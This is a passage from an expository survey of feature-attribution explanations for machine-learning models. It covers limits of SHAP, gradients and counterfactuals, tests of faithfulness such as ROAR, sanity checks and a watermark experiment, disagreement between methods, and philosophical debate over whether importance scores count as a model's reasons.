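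Two models that use only income illustrate the idea behind the proof. Both output 0.6 for an applicant who earns $50,000 and 0.3 for a reference applicant who earns $20,000, so by completeness, income scores 0.3 in both. But as income increases from $45,000 to $55,000, one model's output rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and the other's falls from 0.7 to 0.5. Someone who sees only the score therefore can't tell whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the applicant's output.

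The proof shows how to build a model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen score. The model depends on only one feature, so that feature's score is the model's output at the input minus its average output over the reference. Changing the function away from the input changes that average, and so the score, without affecting how the model responds to small changes in the input.

The theorem doesn't apply to gradients because they aren't complete. For small enough changes, a gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. Contribution scores avoided the zeros under OR because they account for the whole distance to the reference, but this also makes them unreliable for inferring the effect of small changes.

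The theorem concerns the worst model in each group, so scores might still work for most models. To examine this, Bilodeau and colleagues look at a family of simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If n = 2, the input is x = 1, and the reference is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, then the score is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31 per cent of the time.

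How often the signs disagree depends heavily on the reference. If it is always 0.8, which is closer to the input, the score becomes 0.36a − 0.2 and its sign is wrong only about 2 per cent of the time. (Bilodeau and colleagues state a range of 25 to 50 per cent for any reference whose average xⁿ is between 1/2 and 1, but this reference is an exception.)

Experiments on trained networks are more relevant to practice. For each dataset, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks and tested 20 inputs. They used each method's scores to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did better on some simpler tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images. So ordinary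 training doesn't seem to rule out enough of the strange models in the theorem to make SHAP and Integrated Gradients reliable for these questions.

Someone who can run the model can answer these questions without scores. To find the correct answers, Bilodeau and colleagues made 20 copies of each input with different values of the feature and ran the model on them. They recommend this direct approach when a user has a definite question. They cite a clinical trial analysis that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. Removing each criterion and recalculating the measure would test that conclusion directly.

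### What an explanation rules out

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, which first appeared in 2025 and was substantially revised in November 2026, considers a more basic question: does an explanation rule out anything about the model's outputs for other inputs? The answer depends on what the user already knows. The framework represents this knowledge as a class F of possible functions, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of splits. It then defines two smaller sets for an input x₀:

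F_predict = the functions in F with the same output at x₀ as the model

F_explain = the functions in F_predict that also have the same explanation at x₀

Suppose we draw a sample of other inputs at random and list every combination of outputs that F_explain and F_predict each allow for them. The explanation is informative if, for all large enough sample sizes, there is a nonzero probability that F_explain allows fewer combinations than F_predict.

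An explanation can exclude some functions without narrowing down the model's possible outputs on other inputs. For example, a gradient of zero shows that a decision tree doesn't split exactly at the applicant's income. This excludes some trees, but the remaining trees can still produce any outputs on a random sample of applicants that were possible before.

How much one can infer from a score depends on prior knowledge, as the loan rules show. Eight rules with two yes/no features approve the applicant who has both. With the reference (0,0), Shapley values of 1/2 and 1/2 leave only OR and AND. Someone who already knows that the rule is one of those two learns nothing new from these values. With the fair-coin population as the reference, each of the eight rules has a different pair of Shapley values, so the two scores identify the rule.

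Such small classes leave the model little freedom. The table shows what happens in larger ones, for features that vary continuously.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials | Linear functions; functions whose slopes are limited and change at a limited rate |
| Interventional SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
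| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Decision trees of any depth; all continuous functions | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | None of the classes above it in this column | Decision trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

For a linear function, the output and gradient at one input x₀ determine the whole function. But adding tiny wiggles to linear functions can make the gradient uninformative about other inputs, because the wiggles can give the function any slope at x₀ while hardly affecting its outputs. Limiting the size of the slopes doesn't help, because the slope could still change immediately beyond x₀.

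The gradient at one input supports predictions about other inputs only if there is a limit on how fast the slope can change. The limit also determines how far from the original input those predictions stay accurate. Suppose the output rises by 0.02 for each extra $1,000 of income, and this slope changes by at most 0.001 per $1,000. For a raise of $10,000, the gradient predicts that the output will rise by 0.2. The error is at most half of 0.001 × 10², or 0.05, so the true rise is between 0.15 and 0.25.

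SHAP uses outputs far from x₀, but its interventional scores depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x₀. If features vary continuously, a random sample will almost never contain such an input. A deep enough tree can therefore produce any outputs on the sampled inputs, by isolating them in tiny regions, and still keep the same scores at x₀. This holds even if the model is a sum of separate trees, one for each feature, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. A tree of limited depth has too few leaves to do this.

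A counterfactual needs a different kind of guarantee, that it is the nearest one. If the model can be arbitrarily complex, knowing that one other applicant would get the loan reveals nothing about applicants similar to that one. But if that applicant is the nearest counterfactual to x₀, everyone closer to x₀ than that applicant must get the same decision as x₀. Practical search programs don't guarantee that they find the nearest counterfactual.

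Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem, because the negative results in the table hold for any finite number of them. The 2025 version used a new test of whether an explanation is informative, based on how well each set of functions could fit random labels. Any explanation that passes the old test also passes the new one, so failing it is a stronger negative result.

### Explanation cards

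These results suggest giving users some of the missing knowledge about the model along with the explanation. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that providers attach a card to the explanation, stating which conclusions hold for the prediction being explained and over what range of inputs.

In one of their examples, a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease. For a patient aged 43, age has a SHAP score of −0.22. A common kind of plot shows the scores for age across many patients. Most patients of about 43 have scores between −0.3 and −0.1, while one aged 53 has a score of zero. The doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk for the first patient if she were ten years older.

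If the scores for age rise with age, it doesn't follow that a patient's predicted risk would rise if she were older, because changing her age can also change the scores of her other features. For example, the model might treat chest pain during exercise as a warning sign only at certain ages. Günther and colleagues show a case where the scores for age rise with age, but the patient's predicted risk falls when only her age increases.

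The card therefore adds a direct check. It plots the scores for age among the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data and fits a curve through them. The provider also changes the age of each of these patients, keeps everything else fixed and records how the prediction changes. Two dotted lines mark the largest and smallest changes. If the lines are close together and follow the curve, the doctor can use the curve to estimate the effect of a different age. If they are far apart, the plot can't support such an estimate.

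Günther and colleagues also prove that if SHAP scores are stable within a region, the prediction is stable there too. The scores and the average output add up to the prediction, so if each of ten scores varies by at most 0.01 within the region, the prediction varies by at most 0.1. Scores that are guaranteed to vary little enough within a region are informative, even if the model is complex elsewhere.

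A second result concerns how much each score depends on other features. Suppose that, within the region, knowing a feature's value leaves an average variance of at most ε in that feature's score. Then a sum of d functions, one per feature, can approximate the model with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With ten features and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.01, or a typical error of 0.1. That is large for a predicted risk, so with many features, each score must depend very little on the other features for the guarantee to be useful.

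The cards make SHAP safer to use, mostly because of the added check. The dotted lines come from changing the patient's age and rerunning the model, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, and would be just as useful without the SHAP scores. If the provider tests only some of the possible patients in the region, one can't infer from the lines what a complex model does for the others.

Cards for counterfactuals have a similar problem. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old applicant with $4,000 in her account. A bank advises her to reapply when she has $14,000. If she saves $5,000 a year, she will be 34 by then. The advice helps her only if it still holds at 34. It should also hold if she saves more than $14,000, but a complex model doesn't guarantee this.

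One card, written for a decision tree trained on German credit data, gives definite limits for its advice. According to the card, an applicant without savings should save 100 Deutschmarks, and this will work as long as the savings stay above that amount and the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Changes in housing or other loans don't matter, but a change in job or number of dependants might. The card is much more useful than the counterfactual alone, and it can give these limits because a decision tree's splits show where its decisions change.

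### Models that are neither simple nor arbitrary

Most models in use are more complex than a shallow tree, but training doesn't pick functions arbitrarily. A random forest trained on loan records is unlikely to put each future applicant in a tiny region where its decisions are unrelated to those elsewhere. In the framework of *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, this knowledge would shrink F, the class of possible models, and might make explanations informative. But it is hard to describe the smaller class precisely enough to prove anything about it.

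The framework also lets a user exclude a function only if it contradicts the explanation, however unlikely training is to produce it. Someone who sees many similar explanations might reasonably conclude that a strange model is improbable. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* leaves such probabilistic conclusions to future work, along with text and language models.

An explanation counts as informative if it restricts the model's outputs in some region with a probability above zero, so even an informative explanation may be of little use. A gradient that holds for a raise of $1 meets this condition but doesn't help an applicant who expects a raise of $5,000. The framework doesn't yet measure how much an explanation reveals, but a card can at least state the size of the region.

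Another approach is to train models that behave more predictably. Image classifiers trained to resist small changes in their inputs often have gradients that people find easier to interpret than the noisy-looking gradients of ordinary classifiers. This fits the result that gradients become informative when slopes can't change too quickly, although nobody has examined the connection closely. It is less clear that smoothness would help with SHAP, since in Létoffé and colleagues' smooth models the feature that determines the output still has a Shapley value of zero.

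## Testing whether scores are faithful, and why methods disagree

Anything a reader infers from a score depends on the score describing the model correctly. Researchers call an explanation that does so faithful, but faithfulness is hard to test. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, give the reason: if we already knew what was important to a model, we wouldn't need to estimate it. (This is a different Hooker from the one who wrote *Please Stop Permuting Features*.)

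The calculation behind a score often has a correct answer. Under the AND rule with the reference (0,0), for example, income's Shapley value is 1/2. But there is no independent answer for how much income mattered to compare that value with, so tests of faithfulness use a substitute. Some delete the high-scoring features and record how far the output or the accuracy falls. Others scramble the model to see whether the scores change, or plant a feature whose role the researchers already know.

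### Deletion tests

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, describe two common deletion tests. Both reduce the scores to a short list of top features:

sufficiency = output for the input − output with only the listed features kept

comprehensiveness = output for the input − output with the listed features removed

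A good list has a low sufficiency value and a high comprehensiveness value, but a list can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the list for the applicant with both features contains only income, and deleting a feature sets it to 0. Under OR, income is sufficient for the approval but not necessary, so both values are 0, the best possible result for sufficiency and the worst for comprehensiveness. Under AND, income is necessary but not sufficient, so both values are 1 and the list passes only the comprehensiveness test.

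The main objection to deletion tests is that they produce inputs the model never saw in training, such as a sentence full of mask markers. Hooker and colleagues trained an image classifier that was 76.7 per cent accurate on ordinary photographs. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5 per cent. Much of the information was therefore still there, and most of the drop occurred because the first network had not been trained on such images.

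Hase and colleagues think this objection needs a better argument. For one trained model, the output clearly fell because someone replaced the features. The problem, in their view, is that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the output for a strange input depends partly on accidents such as the random starting weights. In their example, a model learns to judge the sentiment of single words. To score a word, a method compares the model's output for that word with its output for a mask marker. The sentiment data never included the marker, so the output for it is largely arbitrary, and it affects every score.

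Their remedy is to add damaged copies of the texts to the training data. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, and it changed which methods scored better. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, they compared LIME with Anchors, which searches for words that are enough to keep a prediction the same. With ordinary models, Anchors had the better (lower) sufficiency value, 11.9 against 20.0 on a scale of 100. With models also trained on damaged text, LIME was better, 27.1 against 31.0. An auditor can't apply this remedy to a model already in use, because the extra training produces a different model.

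Deletion tests are also easy to optimise for. Hase and colleagues tried random lists of tokens and kept the one that scored best. With the same computing budget, this search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. It is useful for finding a short list of tokens that preserves the prediction, but its scores are weaker evidence of faithfulness in any wider sense, because it chose the list using the test itself.

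### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues' own test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), deals with unfamiliar inputs by training new networks on them:

1. Score every pixel in every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of each image, starting with the highest-scoring pixels, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
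4. Compare the result with what happens when the deleted pixels are random.

If a method finds the informative pixels, accuracy should fall faster when those pixels are deleted than when random ones are. On three large photo datasets, gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random deletion. SmoothGrad was no better. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random deletion. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

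ROAR can fail a correct explanation when features are redundant. In the copied-feature example, the lender looks only at income, but everyone with an income also has a guarantor. The correct explanation gives income all the credit. ROAR would delete income and train a new model, which would use the guarantor instead and make the same decisions. Accuracy wouldn't drop, so the explanation would fail the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different model and that redundant features can hide importance. They suggest deleting larger and larger shares of the features until accuracy drops. This can reveal a redundant group, but not which member the original model used.

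Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another problem, which is that the shape of the deleted area affects accuracy after retraining. They deleted half of each image in a set of bird photographs, without using any information about the network. Retrained networks were 71 per cent accurate when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but 28 per cent accurate when they formed a single rectangle. Presumably the network can fill scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels but can't recover what was under a rectangle.

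Blurring a saliency map merges its scattered bright pixels into patches, so it should improve the map's ROAR result. Blurring improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons, although it can't add any information about the network. It also improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, a variant designed to remove other distortions from the test.

Song and colleagues also construct a small example with two fair coins, where the outcome is the result of the first coin. One map marks whichever coin the model treats as important, which may be the useless second one. Another map always marks the first coin, regardless of the model. This map contains no information about the model, yet ROAR scores it higher because the coin it marks for deletion always determines the outcome.

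This bias may explain the success of VarGrad and the squared version of SmoothGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the image. The two methods may still be more faithful than the others, but ROAR can't show that without a correction for shape. Song and colleagues tested only images, so the bias may take a different form in text or tables.

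### Randomisation tests

In 2018 many researchers still judged saliency maps largely by how convincing they looked. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed replacing a network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back toward the input, to see whether the map changes. A map that stays the same can't help anyone debug the network.

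The maps from gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from the version of Grad-CAM that multiplies its map by guided backpropagation, barely changed even when all the weights were random. With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, maps of a bird still looked like the bird after much of the network had been randomized. But the scores lost their original signs almost immediately, so the correlation between the old and new rankings fell to zero when signs were counted. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no network, and its pictures looked very much like some of the saliency maps.

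A second test used networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they could only memorise. Gradients changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed too, but still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

Later work suggests the test is much less decisive than it seemed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that a map of pure noise scores very well, because two unrelated noise patterns have almost nothing in common. Gradient maps are noisy, which helps them pass. Binder and colleagues also point out that scrambling the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after the scrambling. In a deletion test that used blurred patches, guided backpropagation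 clearly beat gradients, the reverse of the 2018 ranking.

The argument about lower layers doesn't justify a map that still looks the same after every layer is scrambled. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result depends on the task. It used images that combined two objects, only one of which determined the label. Gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the correct object in trained networks, and their maps looked different for a random network. Failing the test is therefore a reason to investigate a method on the task at hand. Passing is only weak evidence that a method is faithful, because noise would pass too.

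### The watermark experiment

Clark and colleagues made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs to control what networks could learn from a translucent watermark. In the class-linked version, the watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal. The third version had no watermarks.

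The networks trained on class-linked watermarks clearly used them. Clark and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph. These networks' AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermarks in the test photographs were balanced. Networks trained on balanced watermarks stayed at about 0.89 on all three kinds of test data.

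Clark and colleagues then gave every network each test photograph twice, once with the watermark and once without. They scored the pixels with deconvolution (a precursor of guided backpropagation), Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of relevance propagation. Ignoring signs, they divided the average score in the watermark's area by the average score over the whole image. This ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, whichever version of the data the network had trained on. If the scores mainly reflected what a network had learned, the ratio should have been much higher for the class-linked networks than for the balanced ones.

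| Possible explanation for differences in the ratio | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Whether the test photograph has a watermark | 45–67% |
| Whether training watermarks were class-linked or balanced | 2–3% |
| Whether training watermarks were class-linked, balanced or absent | 8–31% |

The last row shows that training had some effect. The ratio was highest for networks trained without watermarks, so novelty seems to raise the scores. Whether the watermark was informative made almost no difference.

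A further check pointed to brightness as one cause. Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding, so that high numbers meant dark pixels, and retrained the networks. The photographs looked the same and the networks were about as accurate. But the pale watermark now lowered the ratio for Gradient SHAP and one version of relevance propagation, and for Integrated Gradients in the networks that had seen watermarks. This fits how a method like Integrated Gradients works with an all-zero reference: it multiplies each pixel's value by an average slope, and pale pixels now had low values. Deconvolution and the other version of relevance propagation still gave the watermark high scores, apparently because of its sharp edges.

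The experiment undermines a well-known success of attribution. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues used relevance propagation on a classifier that distinguished horses from cars, and the map highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class than the other. People took this as proof that attribution can reveal when a model relies on a shortcut. Clark and colleagues' results suggest that the map might have highlighted the watermark even if it had been equally common in both classes. The classifier may well have relied on the watermark, but showing this requires changing the watermark and observing the output, or finding a fall in accuracy like the one in the cat and dog experiment.

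Some of the high scores may describe the networks correctly, because an uninformative watermark can still affect a network's output. A network might use it as a suppressor, or react to it because it is unfamiliar. AUROC doesn't rule this out, because it measures how well a network ranks photographs and not how far each output moves. Even then, the scores wouldn't help a developer find shortcuts, since the harmless watermark would look as suspicious as the harmful one. Ignoring signs may also have hidden a difference, since signs were the first thing to change when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network.

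The result covers one small type of convolutional network and five methods at their default settings. A second study, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, found a similar pattern when the researchers changed the lightness of whole images, although deconvolution behaved better. Neither study tested large modern vision models, language models or tabular data, so they are not evidence that a SHAP score for income mostly reflects how large the number is. For image classifiers, though, a bright patch on a conspicuous object is poor evidence that the network has learned to rely on that object.

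### How often methods disagree

When no test settles which method is right, people often run several and hope they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Almost all of them thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs instead.

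Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common.
- Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists.
- Sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign in both.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.
- Rank correlation compares the order of a chosen set of features.
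- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs from that set that both explanations put in the same order.

Suppose the top three features are income, age and debt, in that order, in one explanation, and income, debt and savings in another. Their feature agreement is 2/3 because they share income and debt, but their rank agreement is 1/3 because only income has the same rank in both.

They then compared six methods on data about criminal defendants and loan applicants, and on news articles and photographs. For a neural network that classified news articles, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. For photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored large patches, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. Some of the higher figures are less impressive than they look, because the data on defendants had only seven features.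 Any two lists of five must then share at least three, so feature agreement couldn't fall below 0.6.

In a separate survey, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP in 67 per cent of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7 per cent. Their reasons included a method's theory or publication date, a match with their own intuition, and the habit of using LIME or SHAP for tabular data. Of the 14 who had encountered disagreements in their own work, half resolved them with personal rules of thumb, and five had no way to resolve them. Choosing the explanation that matches intuition is particularly risky when the goal is to find out whether a model behaves unexpectedly.

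### Different questions, chance and mistakes

Much of this disagreement arises because the methods estimate different quantities, so it isn't evidence that any of them has failed. On the tabular data, gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Han and colleagues later explained that the first pair estimates slopes and the second estimates contributions. The low correlation between attention weights and gradients in the attention dispute is ambiguous for the same reason. Two methods can even give opposite signs and both be correct, as when LIME gives a low income a negative coefficient although the slope is positive.

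Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to five choices: the value function, the reference, the path from the reference to the input, the neighbourhood in which a method like LIME samples, and the rule for passing an output back through a network. If two explanations differ in any of these, their scores may disagree for that reason alone.

Comparing two estimates of the same quantity helps to separate the causes of disagreement. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) scored database columns with four methods. Two of them, Monte Carlo sampling and KernelSHAP, estimate the same Shapley values in different ways, so any difference between their scores must come from estimation. Their scores were often very similar, and so were those from the third method, removing one column at a time. The fourth, mask learning,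 often distributed importance differently, probably because it looks for a set of columns that is sufficient as a whole. Most methods ranked the columns similarly when the model predicted a number, but much less so when it predicted a class.

Chance matters when a program estimates Shapley values from a sample. Monte Carlo sampling draws random orders of the features and averages what each feature adds. Under AND with the reference (0,0), income adds either 0 or 1, with equal probability. After n random orders, its estimated score is typically off by

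0.5/√n

With 100 orders, the typical error is 0.05, and two runs would typically differ by about 0.07. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many orders. Even then, rankings can change between runs. Income and the guarantor have equal Shapley values here, so which one ranks higher in a given run is random. Repeating the calculation with a new random seed shows whether a ranking depends on the sample.

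Sampling explains little of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found, because they increased the number of samples until the scores hardly changed. The defendant data has seven features, which form only 128 sets, so they computed the Shapley values exactly. For the loan data, which has 20 features, they used 3,000 samples.

Repeating a run won't catch a mistake in the software, because the mistake will recur. To catch such mistakes, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, build small neural networks by hand, each with one known behaviour. In one, some features cancel the effect of others. In another, a value of zero is meaningful, as when a heart rate of 0 means that the heart has stopped. Gradient times input would give that heart rate a score of zero. Building the networks by hand avoids the risk that a network trained on artificial data hasn't learned the rule that generated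 the data. The tests uncovered a discrepancy in how a popular software library implemented a method.

Even a model with known workings can have more than one correct set of scores. Lee and colleagues include networks that compute AND and OR, and specify the scores they expect. But under AND, income can correctly score either 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the score measures the effect of removing it or its share of the approval. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often give similar scores, but the impossibility theorem applies to both, so even when they agree, they can mislead someone who wants to know the effect of a small change.

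## Are feature weights the model's reasons?

When a loan officer refuses an applicant, we can ask for the officer's reasons. If a model refuses the same applicant, the bank might report a large negative score for debt. Philosophers disagree about whether such a score, even a perfectly faithful one, can be read as the model's reason for refusing. The answer affects what an applicant or an overseer can expect from a list of scores.

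### Causes, motivating reasons and normative reasons

Suppose a loan officer and a loan model both refuse an applicant whose file shows high debt. "Because of her debt" could describe a cause of the refusal, meaning that both would have approved the loan if the file had shown less debt. The officer's decision may also have causes the officer would never mention, such as a sleepless night.

The phrase could also refer to a motivating reason, the consideration for which someone acted. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) use a standard definition, on which a motivating reason is something the agent sees as counting in favour of the act. The officer believes that people with this much debt often fail to repay, and refuses for that reason. The sleepless night may have made the officer stricter, but the officer didn't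 see it as counting in favour of refusing.

The phrase could instead give a normative reason, a fact that actually counts in favour of refusing. If the file is out of date and the applicant cleared her debt last month, the debt was the officer's motivating reason but not a normative one. If she still owes the debt but the officer refused her because of her accent, the debt was a normative reason to refuse her, but the officer didn't act on it.

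Most importance scores compare a model's outputs or errors under different inputs, so they are closest to causes. None of them includes a judgement about whether a feature such as debt ought to count. A model that refuses people because of their race can have scores that are complete and faithful. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) point out in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that describing how a system produced an outcome doesn't directly address whether the outcome was right.

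Scores can still help people judge a decision. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that LIME and SHAP sometimes provide "justificatory reasons", which let researchers check whether a classifier's decisions are morally acceptable. But this check also requires moral knowledge that the scores don't provide. For example, a high score for race is alarming because the reader already knows that race shouldn't affect the decision.

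*Justifiability and AI* (2026) proposes giving up on motivating reasons. It argues that an effective explanation would need them but can't provide them, while a justification needs only normative reasons. On this view, a bank could defend a refusal by pointing to the applicant's debt and the evidence that such debts lead to default, without knowing how its model works. That may be enough to show the refusal was correct, but it wouldn't tell the applicant whether the model refused her because of her debt or her postcode.

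### How we explain human decisions

The best-known argument for reading explanations of models as reasons is Zerilli's, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*. He begins with how officials explain their decisions. If a council bans tall buildings, residents would learn more from two or three considerations, such as the council's wish to protect local recreation areas, than from published scans of its members' brains during the vote.

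Models now make decisions that officials used to make, and Zerilli argues that they should therefore meet the same standard as officials unless there is a special reason for a different one. Nobody can follow a large neural network's calculations step by step, but the same is true of a brain's.

Zerilli also argues that this standard is good in its own right. An explanation that cites beliefs and aims is short enough to understand. It also lets people predict, better than chance, what the decision-maker will do in other cases, so they can check the explanation. If debt was the officer's reason, a similar applicant with the same debt should usually get the same answer. He accepts that prediction alone isn't enough, since someone could simulate an agent perfectly without understanding it.

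To address whether a model has beliefs and aims, Zerilli uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent when this makes its behaviour easier to predict. For example, it is easier to predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win than by studying its code. Zerilli claims only that something plays the role of desires in our predictions, not that the program literally has them.

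His main example is a neural network with 80 inputs that assesses whether prisoners will reoffend. Its "beliefs" are the facts about a prisoner and the generalisations it has learned. One generalisation might be that anyone over 21 whose offence is more serious than category 8 is high risk. Given a few such rules, we can predict that the network will class a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence in category 7 as low risk.

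Zerilli wrote these rules himself, so the example doesn't show that real networks have such simple ones. He supports that claim with Dressel and Farid's research on an American risk assessment tool with 137 inputs, which he describes as predictable from a person's age and previous convictions. Dressel and Farid found that a classifier using those two features predicted reoffending about as accurately as the tool did. Two equally accurate classifiers can disagree about many people, so this doesn't show that the tool's own scores were predictable from those two features.

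Zerilli's standard also rules out many of the explanations he wants to defend. Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing when used to predict how a network's output would respond to a change in one feature. Both methods fail to meet his standard for that purpose, although LIME did better on some simple datasets.

Zerilli adds that these systems are too simple to have deceptive motives, so we can assume that their "reasons" are given in good faith. But the people who build a system can design it to mislead, even if it has no motives of its own. Slack and colleagues, for example, designed biased classifiers to get harmless-looking scores from LIME and SHAP.

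### What a responsible overseer needs

Baum and colleagues start from responsibility instead. In their example, a hiring system ranks April, a Black woman, low, and the manager, Herbert, rejects her on its advice. The system is biased, but Herbert has good grounds to trust it. He knows he is rejecting April but has no way to know that he is discriminating against her.

They argue that people are directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing under the relevant description. Someone who flicks a light switch and unknowingly electrocutes a neighbour may be responsible for flicking the switch but not for the electrocution. In the same way, Herbert isn't responsible for the discrimination, and perhaps nobody is. An explanation could change this by showing that April's college, hobbies and postcode lowered her rank. Herbert may then notice that the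 college is historically Black and become suspicious.

Herbert most needs an explanation when he and the system disagree. Suppose he had put April in his top three and the system had not. The system may be biased, or it may have found that people with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell which is true, so he can't decide responsibly and any choice he makes is arbitrary. When he and the system agree, he adds nothing to the decision. Baum and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as when either Herbert or the system has a clearly better track record.

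Two human experts would resolve such a disagreement by exchanging reasons. They could find out whether they disagree about the facts, such as how much experience April has, or about how those facts bear on the decision. To apply this to software, Baum and colleagues loosen the definition of a motivating reason. A consideration can count in favour of something "in the agent's eyes" without the agent being aware of it, as long as the information plays the right role in determining the output. They see LIME's simple stand-in model as a starting point for finding such reasons. If LIME highlights the snow in a photograph that the original model classified as a wolf, the overseer can see that something has gone wrong.

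This is a strong argument for giving Herbert more information, but the information needn't be the system's reasons. An engineer could tell him that the system's ratings fall sharply for graduates of certain colleges, which is a statement about causes and should make him just as suspicious. Even if people need a system's reasons, that need isn't evidence that it has any. Taylor's *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* starts from a need like Herbert's and concludes, more pessimistically, that the motives for wanting explanations often call for information about reasons, which automated systems may be unable to provide.

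### Graff's reply

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that both Zerilli and Baum and colleagues are mistaken. The argument has five premises:

1. There are two main families of views about what a reason explanation is. One refers to the causes or dispositions behind an action, and the other to an interpretation of it.
2. On causal or dispositional views, the states behind the action must ground a normative attitude, such as taking debt to count against lending.
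3. It is unclear how the states of a black-box model could ground such an attitude.
4. On interpretative views, a reason explanation shows the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. The decision-maker must have recognisable concerns and beliefs, and the explainer must be able to answer normative why-questions about them accurately.
5. Black-box models, and the methods for explaining them, don't meet these conditions.

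Graff concludes that these explanations are better thought of as causal, and that calling them reasons could lead users to expect too much of them and rely on them too heavily.

The premises about normative attitudes rest on a real difference between the officer and the model. Both respond to debt, but the officer also takes it to count against lending. If someone points out that the debt is a mortgage on a house worth far more, the officer can admit that it shouldn't have counted. A loan model gives a different output if someone enters different figures, but it can't consider whether debt should matter. Baum and colleagues' looser definition doesn't require this ability, so even very simple systems can have reasons. A vending machine would qualify because it releases a drink based on information about a coin's weight, but few people would call that weight the machine's reason.

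Defenders can answer that "it is unclear how" is a weak premise. It is also unclear how neurons ground normative attitudes, and nobody concludes that loan officers don't have reasons. This is a good reply to anyone who claims that no machine could ever have reasons. But loan officers, unlike loan models, defend their judgements, qualify them and sometimes withdraw them, which is independent evidence that the officers have normative attitudes.

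The reply is more promising for more capable systems. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that there are good reasons to view some AI systems as intentional agents that choose between alternatives. Explaining their behaviour this way answers questions such as why a trading system made a trade rather than holding back. This kind of explanation might suit a system that compares possible actions and plans ahead, but it doesn't obviously suit a regression that takes in an applicant's details and returns a probability of default.

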